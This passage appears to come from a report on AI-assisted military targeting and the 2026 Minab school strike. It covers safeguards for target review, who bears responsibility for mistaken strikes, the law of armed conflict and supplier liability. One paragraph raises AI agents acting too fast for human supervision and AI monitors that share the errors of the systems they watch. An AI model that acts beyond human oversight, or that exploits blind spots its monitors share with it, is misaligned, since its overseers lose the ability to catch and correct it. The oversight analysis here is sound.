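Much of the programme was unfinished before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined a 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, after slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee. Two senior officials then proposed large cuts. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but units acted as if he had approved the cuts. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and for instructors who taught staff to challenge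 a plan's assumptions.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff said units continued to meet their legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no further evidence for its objections.

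Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders slow to act. Central Command's leaders disagreed, writing in a memo quoted by Defense One (2026) that the work had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The published extract gives no figures and the leaders were defending their own programme, but they would have little reason to defend one that only hindered them.

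### Seven ways to make review more effective

A headquarters or a company can add safeguards that don't depend on one tired reviewer noticing a mistake. These safeguards catch different errors, and few have been measured in military use.

| Design | Catches | Misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | Actions outside a set area, time or size | Mistakes within the limits | Routine use in trading and weapons |
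| Second review from separate data | Errors in the first reviewer's source | Errors in both sources | Some military use; no published catch rate |
| Expiry dates on records | Entries nobody has checked for years | Recent changes, careless renewals | Routine use on the web; a proposal for targets |
| Random audits | Unsuspected types of error | Most individual errors | Established method; little public data on strikes |
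| Seeded errors | Reviewers who have stopped checking | Types of error nobody thought to plant | Laboratory tests and airport use |
| Enforced delays | Errors that new information would reveal | Errors that more time cannot reveal | Use in banking; mixed laboratory results |
| Software that re-checks targets | Contradictions between records | Errors shared with the software's data | An Army exercise measured speed |

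**Limits set in advance**, such as a smaller search area, do not depend on a human reacting in time. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it searches 400 square kilometres with two civilian lorries per square kilometre, it will wrongly attack 0.8 lorries per mission on average. If it searches only 25 square kilometres, the average falls to 0.05, or one lorry every 20 missions. But the drone will also find only a sixteenth as many launchers, if they are evenly spread.

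Directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Such limits would not have saved the friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down, because the aircraft were inside the area Patriot was defending. A no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites also sets limits in advance, but it protects only the sites that someone has added to it. According to ProPublica, a key question is whether the school at Minab was on the list.

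A second review using separate data is the most direct protection against common-cause errors, but it takes a lot of staff time. At the average of 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, ten specialists working eight hours each would have 14 minutes per target, and one specialist would have 85 seconds. If a proper civilian assessment takes two hours, ten people can complete 40 a day. Even Central Command's full team would therefore have had to choose which targets to examine, such as those near homes or with old entries.

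Independent checks require separate data as well as separate people. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but both may be looking at the same blurred photograph, just as the Belgrade databases repeated one outdated address.

**Expiry dates** would force somebody to look at an old record again. If a share *h* of buildings changes use each year and staff recheck every record once every *E* years, then on average about

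*hE* / 2

of the records are out of date at any moment, because the typical record is halfway through its term. With *h* at 1 per cent, a seven-year term leaves 3.5 per cent of records wrong and a two-year term leaves 1 per cent. For a database of 20,000 buildings, a two-year term means 10,000 checks a year. At an hour each, that is full-time work for about five people.

The security certificates that websites use to prove their identity already work this way, and browsers warn visitors when one has expired. In February 2020, Microsoft's Teams service went down for several hours because the company had let a certificate expire. An expired target record could likewise block an urgent strike on a building that is still a barracks. A commander could choose to have the system warn staff instead of blocking the strike, but staff in a hurry can dismiss the warning. They can also renew a record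 without looking at the building.

Random audits show how common errors are, including errors nobody suspected. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated entries. A thorough check of 200 randomly chosen targets would find at least one outdated entry about 99% of the time and four on average, enough to justify rechecking the whole list. A sample of 50 would find none about a third of the time.

Auditors need larger samples to measure rare errors. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one strike in 1,000 hits a civilian building by mistake, they would have to examine about 3,000 strikes and find no such error. They would also need reliable information about what each strike hit. The abandoned database was meant to hold standard records of civilian harm. According to The Intercept, Admiral Cooper knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation in May 2026, although 13,629 munitions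 had been used against Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. The reported check of Lavender's identifications also used a sample, but it was not an independent audit.

**Seeded errors** are known mistakes that a supervisor slips into a reviewer's queue. Airports use X-ray software that does this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to a picture of a bag and telling the screener afterwards. One reason to seed errors is that people are more likely to miss rare targets. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Seeding makes errors less rare and gives reviewers feedback that they seldom get from real cases.

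A headquarters that adds ten false targets to 1,000 real ones each day would have 50 results within a week. If reviewers caught 40 of them, their catch rate would be 80 per cent, give or take 11 percentage points. At five minutes each, the extra checks would take less than an hour a day. The main danger is that somebody attacks a false target, so software must remove every planted error after the review, whatever the reviewer decided. The test also provides little information about mistakes that its designers did not imagine. For example, planting only buses labelled as launchers won't show whether reviewers would notice a school labelled as a barracks.

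**Enforced delays** help when somebody uses the time to get new information. Let *e* be the probability that a delay reveals a mistake, and *m* the probability that a real target escapes during it. With *H* again the harm of a wrongful strike and *L* the harm of missing a real target, the delay is worth having roughly when *eH* is greater than *mL*. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target and a day's delay reveals a mistake in 1 per cent of cases, the delay is worth having as long as fewer than 9 per cent of real targets escape. A mobile launcher may be gone in half an hour, while a headquarters building can't move, although the people in it can leave.

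Since October 2024, UK rules have allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they suspect fraud, so they can contact the customer. A delay before strikes on buildings with many people inside is still a proposal. Extra time had mixed results in the face-matching and medical experiments, so a commander who imposes a delay should also specify what staff must check before it ends.

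Software can re-check every entry in a list of thousands of targets against newer images, street maps and public websites, which no team could do by hand. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the 20 outdated entries among 1,000 targets, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 65 targets, 16 of them outdated. Ten specialists spending two hours on each flagged target would finish in less than two working days, whereas examining all 1,000 would take them five weeks. The four outdated entries that the software missed would remain on the list.

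The Civilian Protection Center has built a prototype AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That figure does not show how accurate the assessments were. The Center also helped develop a tool based on Maven that shows commanders more of the civilian surroundings. A defence official told The Intercept that the tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

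Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI agents in many cases act too fast and too often for detailed human supervision, so technology companies already rely on AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A monitoring system may make the same mistakes as the system it monitors if both were trained on the same data or read the same records.

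Reviewers may also check less once they know that software has looked first. Some officers at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence even when it had no check for it. Now that Palantir has added one, staff have more reason to rely on the software, so the command needs to know how often the check fails. It could find out by planting outdated entries in exercises and counting how many the software misses and how many of those the staff catch.

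## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Sometimes every check fails and a missile hits the wrong building. Suppose a lieutenant has to approve or reject 1,000 targets in one shift, with 20 seconds for each. Her screen shows a building labeled "barracks" with a score of 0.93. She can't open the images used to produce the label or see when anyone last checked the label. She approves the target, and the missile hits a clinic that had moved into the building two years earlier.

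At least five people or organisations contributed to that decision.

| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, the agency that maintains the target database | Nobody had checked the entry for years | The entry, and how often staff recheck entries |
| Developer, the company that wrote the software | The software repeats whatever the database contains | A warning for old entries |
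| Integrator, the office that connected software and data | Which databases it had left out and what reviewers could see | Both |
| Commander | The number of targets and reviewers, and the time per target | All of these |
| Operator, the lieutenant | The label and the score | Her answer |

Companies divide the work in a similar way. A bank clerk might refuse a mortgage because the applicant's credit file contains a stranger's debts. A credit bureau owns the data, a vendor wrote the scoring software, the bank's engineers connected the two, and a manager decides how many files the clerk has to finish in an hour.

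### Knowledge, control and speed

People normally blame someone for harm only if she could have foreseen and prevented it. They would blame a driver for a crash caused by brake failure if she had ignored a warning light, but not if the brakes had failed without warning.

Speed weakens both conditions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets have outdated entries and the lieutenant cannot tell from her screen which ones. She can still reject targets, but if she rejects 100 at random, she will on average prevent two mistaken strikes and block 98 justified ones.

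The pace the commander set took away most of the lieutenant's knowledge and control, but not his own. He doesn't know which 20 entries are wrong either, but he could learn from an audit that there are about 20. Spending five minutes on each target with a current image would take 83 hours of work, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. He can ask for the staff to do this or strike fewer targets.

When a missile is already on its way, the enemy sets the pace, and the decisions that matter are earlier ones about training and automatic modes. The school at Minab, by contrast, was a fixed building. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, points out that a long military build-up had given American planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets carefully.

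### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary machine answers for its faults because the maker can predict how it will behave, and an owner who ignores the manual answers for misusing the machine. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience. Matthias argued that its maker and operator cannot always predict what it will do, and that it would be unfair to blame them for what they could not predict.

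In 2007 Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered a case where such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make unexpected choices, and the commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be blamed for the deaths.

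Nothing unpredictable happened in the lieutenant's case, although it looks like such a gap because she did not know about the clinic, the developer did not write the entry, and the commander never saw the target. The software repeated an old entry, as its designers intended, and anyone who knew that staff did not recheck entries could expect some to be wrong.

Even if a learned model had mistaken the clinic for a barracks and nobody could reconstruct why, testers could have estimated beforehand how often it makes such mistakes. A factory owner who skips boiler inspections is to blame for an explosion even though he could not have predicted when it would happen. Sparrow's argument is more convincing when a model is used in conditions that no test covered, because nobody knows its error rate there. Still, a commander who uses a model knowing that it is untested in those conditions is taking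 a risk, and he can answer for that.

It is still hard in practice to hold anyone to account when many people each contribute a little to a decision, because each can say the others are responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

### The moral crumple zone

According to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, human operators often take the blame for accidents even though they had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009.

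The lieutenant could easily be blamed for the attack on the clinic. Her name and the time are on the approval, while the commander's decision about staffing is in a different file, if anyone wrote it down. An inquiry that starts from the final approval would identify her immediately and could truthfully report that she approved the attack. Punishing her would do little to prevent similar attacks, because her replacement would see the same screen for the same 20 seconds.

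However, the nearest operator is sometimes at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators criticised both her inattention and the company's supervision of its drivers. Unlike the lieutenant, Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking at the road. Elish's term is a good reason for an inquiry to look beyond the last person involved, but it can't establish who was at fault.

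American inquiries into mistaken strikes have rarely ended with heavy blame for anyone. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the military imposed only minimal discipline afterwards and has disciplined staff in only a few such cases. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for prosecutions.

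### Crootof's case against the institution

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the institution that chose the process responsible. She accepts that AI can multiply old errors and add new ones, but argues that careful design can reduce most of them, and that the Pentagon had been building such safeguards until it scrapped them under Hegseth.

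Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. She takes this as a sign that protecting civilians makes a force more effective. Better intelligence could also explain the link, since it would improve both figures.

Her argument fits the lieutenant's case best. The army set the 20 seconds, hid the sources from the lieutenant and left the entry unchecked, and it could have changed all three. But an institution cannot go to prison, and blaming it can hide the people who made its choices. A commander who read an audit showing 20 outdated entries and changed nothing deserves more blame than one who never received the audit. Anyone who blames the institution should therefore also ask who in it knew what.

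Months after Crootof wrote in April 2026, officials said that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Their account makes the software look more relevant to the Minab strike than it did in April. It does not absolve the institution, which was responsible for making sure its staff knew what the software did not check.

Crootof also identifies a legal gap different from the one Matthias described. If nobody acted wilfully there is no war crime, and if the state broke no rule it owes nothing, so the victims of such an accident have no legal remedy. She proposes a mechanism to compensate them. After Kunduz, according to ProPublica, the United States offered families $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, an analyst who costs $150,000 a year would have to prevent 25 deaths a year to save as much as she costs. If the payment were $1 million, preventing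 one death every six years would be enough. Whether such payments would influence commanders depends on whose budget the money comes from.

### What the law requires

Several legal rules could apply to a decision like the lieutenant's, and each requires different proof.

| Rule | Who answers | What an accuser has to show | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions | Those who plan and decide attacks, and their state | They left out a practical check | Probably breached |
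| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with intent or, on many readings, recklessness | Hard to prove against the lieutenant |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that he knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish | Does not apply if she committed no crime |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke a rule | Applies without a guilty individual |
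| Product liability | The maker | A defect caused the harm | Rarely reaches military suppliers |
| Supervisory duties | A firm and its managers | They lacked adequate controls | Apply to regulated businesses |

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty that contains this wording, but Kumar explains that lawyers regard the duty as binding custom. Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual has also included an instruction for its forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

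The lieutenant could not feasibly check anything in 20 seconds, but a senior commander could have ordered new images months earlier. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command. Boothby adds that an inquiry must judge people by the information available to them at the time.

Skipping a feasible check breaks the law but is not automatically a war crime. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which one. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean intentionally. After the Kunduz strike, it found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it reserved the label "war crime" for intentional acts.

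Command responsibility fits the lieutenant's case poorly because it makes a superior liable for crimes that his subordinates commit, and a subordinate who knew too little to be guilty has committed no crime. The rule is therefore harder to use against a commander who lets his reviewers see less. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander himself was reckless, for instance because he knew that the entries were out of date.

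Kumar writes that under state responsibility, a government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation, even if no individual is guilty. But governments often pay without accepting a legal duty to do so. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

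In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission saw no evidence of military use of the school there, which was clearly identifiable as a civilian building. In the mission's view, the United States' failure to update its intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway.

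The experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The campaigning site Antiwar.com summarised this as an intentional attack on a school building, which readers could easily misunderstand. American forces aimed at the building, but this does not mean they knew children were inside. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

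According to The Straits Times, the mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the other accounts, including Bloomberg's reconstruction, in which officials describe an old database entry. Both may be true, since planners could have believed that a commander was inside what they took for a naval building. A report about a commander would help explain some haste, but staff could have checked the building's use long before the report arrived.

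The finding is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports.

The US government rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the United States had left the Council. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. In June, President Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

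Trump's statement doesn't address the charge of recklessness. The two sides disagree about the law as well as the facts. The US military takes "wilfully" to mean on purpose, so an honest mistake can't be a war crime, but on the mission's reading it still could be.

Recklessness is also harder to establish for a person than for a state. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 knew that the entry was wrong but did not choose the target, and nobody has shown that the analyst's note reached the people who did. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that the failure to verify was so plain that targeting staff could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. But an officer who never opened the satellite images, which plainly showed a school, may have believed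 the label. Bo's argument would be stronger against someone who knew how old the intelligence was and approved the target anyway.

Boothby thinks Iran also appears to have committed a breach by putting a school beside a military compound. If he is right, Iran shares responsibility for the danger to the children, but the attackers still had to verify what they were hitting.

### What suppliers answer for

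Palantir has said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is hard to dispute, because government agencies maintained the target database. Whether Palantir had a duty to identify deficiencies depends on what the Pentagon had ordered and what the company had told users.

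Bo writes that platforms of this kind have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had such a function and the command did not use it, the command was at fault. She argues that configuring such a system badly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The officials in Bloomberg's account suggest that no such check existed. If so, it matters whether Palantir had led staff to expect one or they had assumed it was there. No published account settles this. Palantir built a check afterwards, so it was possible, but this does not show that the company owed one earlier.

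Victims can rarely sue a military supplier. Crootof notes that contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims because the shootdown was part of combat.

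Commercial suppliers have less protection. A new EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of it. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so a trader who loses money through a faulty algorithm would have to claim some other way, such as under the contract.

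A company that uses the software also answers for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Financial firms have supervisory duties that apply before anyone suffers a loss. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for inadequate controls without having to prove that any employee meant harm.

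### The records an investigator would need

To divide responsibility for the strike on the clinic, an investigator would need to reconstruct what each contributor knew and could change.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Version and date of the database entry | Who last checked the building, and when |
| Label, score and warnings on the screen | What the lieutenant could have known |
| Alternatives, including other targets and newer images | Whether she had a better choice or a way to check |
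| Times at which she opened and approved the target | How long she spent on it |
| Her reason for approving | What she checked and what she assumed |
| Orders on staffing, settings and number of targets | Who decided that she had 20 seconds |

Without the last row, the log would record the lieutenant's click in detail but omit the decisions that limited her, which would leave her in Elish's crumple zone. The other records can also mislead. Twenty seconds may be too little time for an unfamiliar site but plenty for one she studied the day before. If she has to pick a reason from a menu, she may choose "military use confirmed" every time.

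Crootof writes that in the Vincennes case, the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it, but Kahn and colleagues write that the crew overruled a correct identification. The ship's recorded data show that the crew wrongly reported that the airliner was descending, but don't show why experienced sailors made that mistake.

Boothby's questions for the Minab inquiry address many of the same issues. He asks which maps and images planners consulted, which sources they ignored and why, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided. He argues that nobody who may be implicated should take part in the inquiry, and that the findings and the evidence for them should become public as far as national security allows.

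Some of these records probably exist, since Maven reportedly tags its data. Bo also describes methods for logging decisions so that any later changes can be detected. However, Central Command could not say whether AI had contributed to the 2024 strikes in Iraq, so either the records were missing or nobody had connected them to the strikes.

Some commercial rules are more precise. High-frequency traders in the EU must keep records of their orders for five years, and trading firms must identify the person or algorithm that made each investment decision. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires their users to keep the logs for at least six months.

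Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released the interviews or its report. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft also seeks the report's release. The House deadline may have little effect, because the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete. Officials have described the investigation as nearly complete for several months, The Straits Times reports, but the Pentagon said in October that it was still going on.
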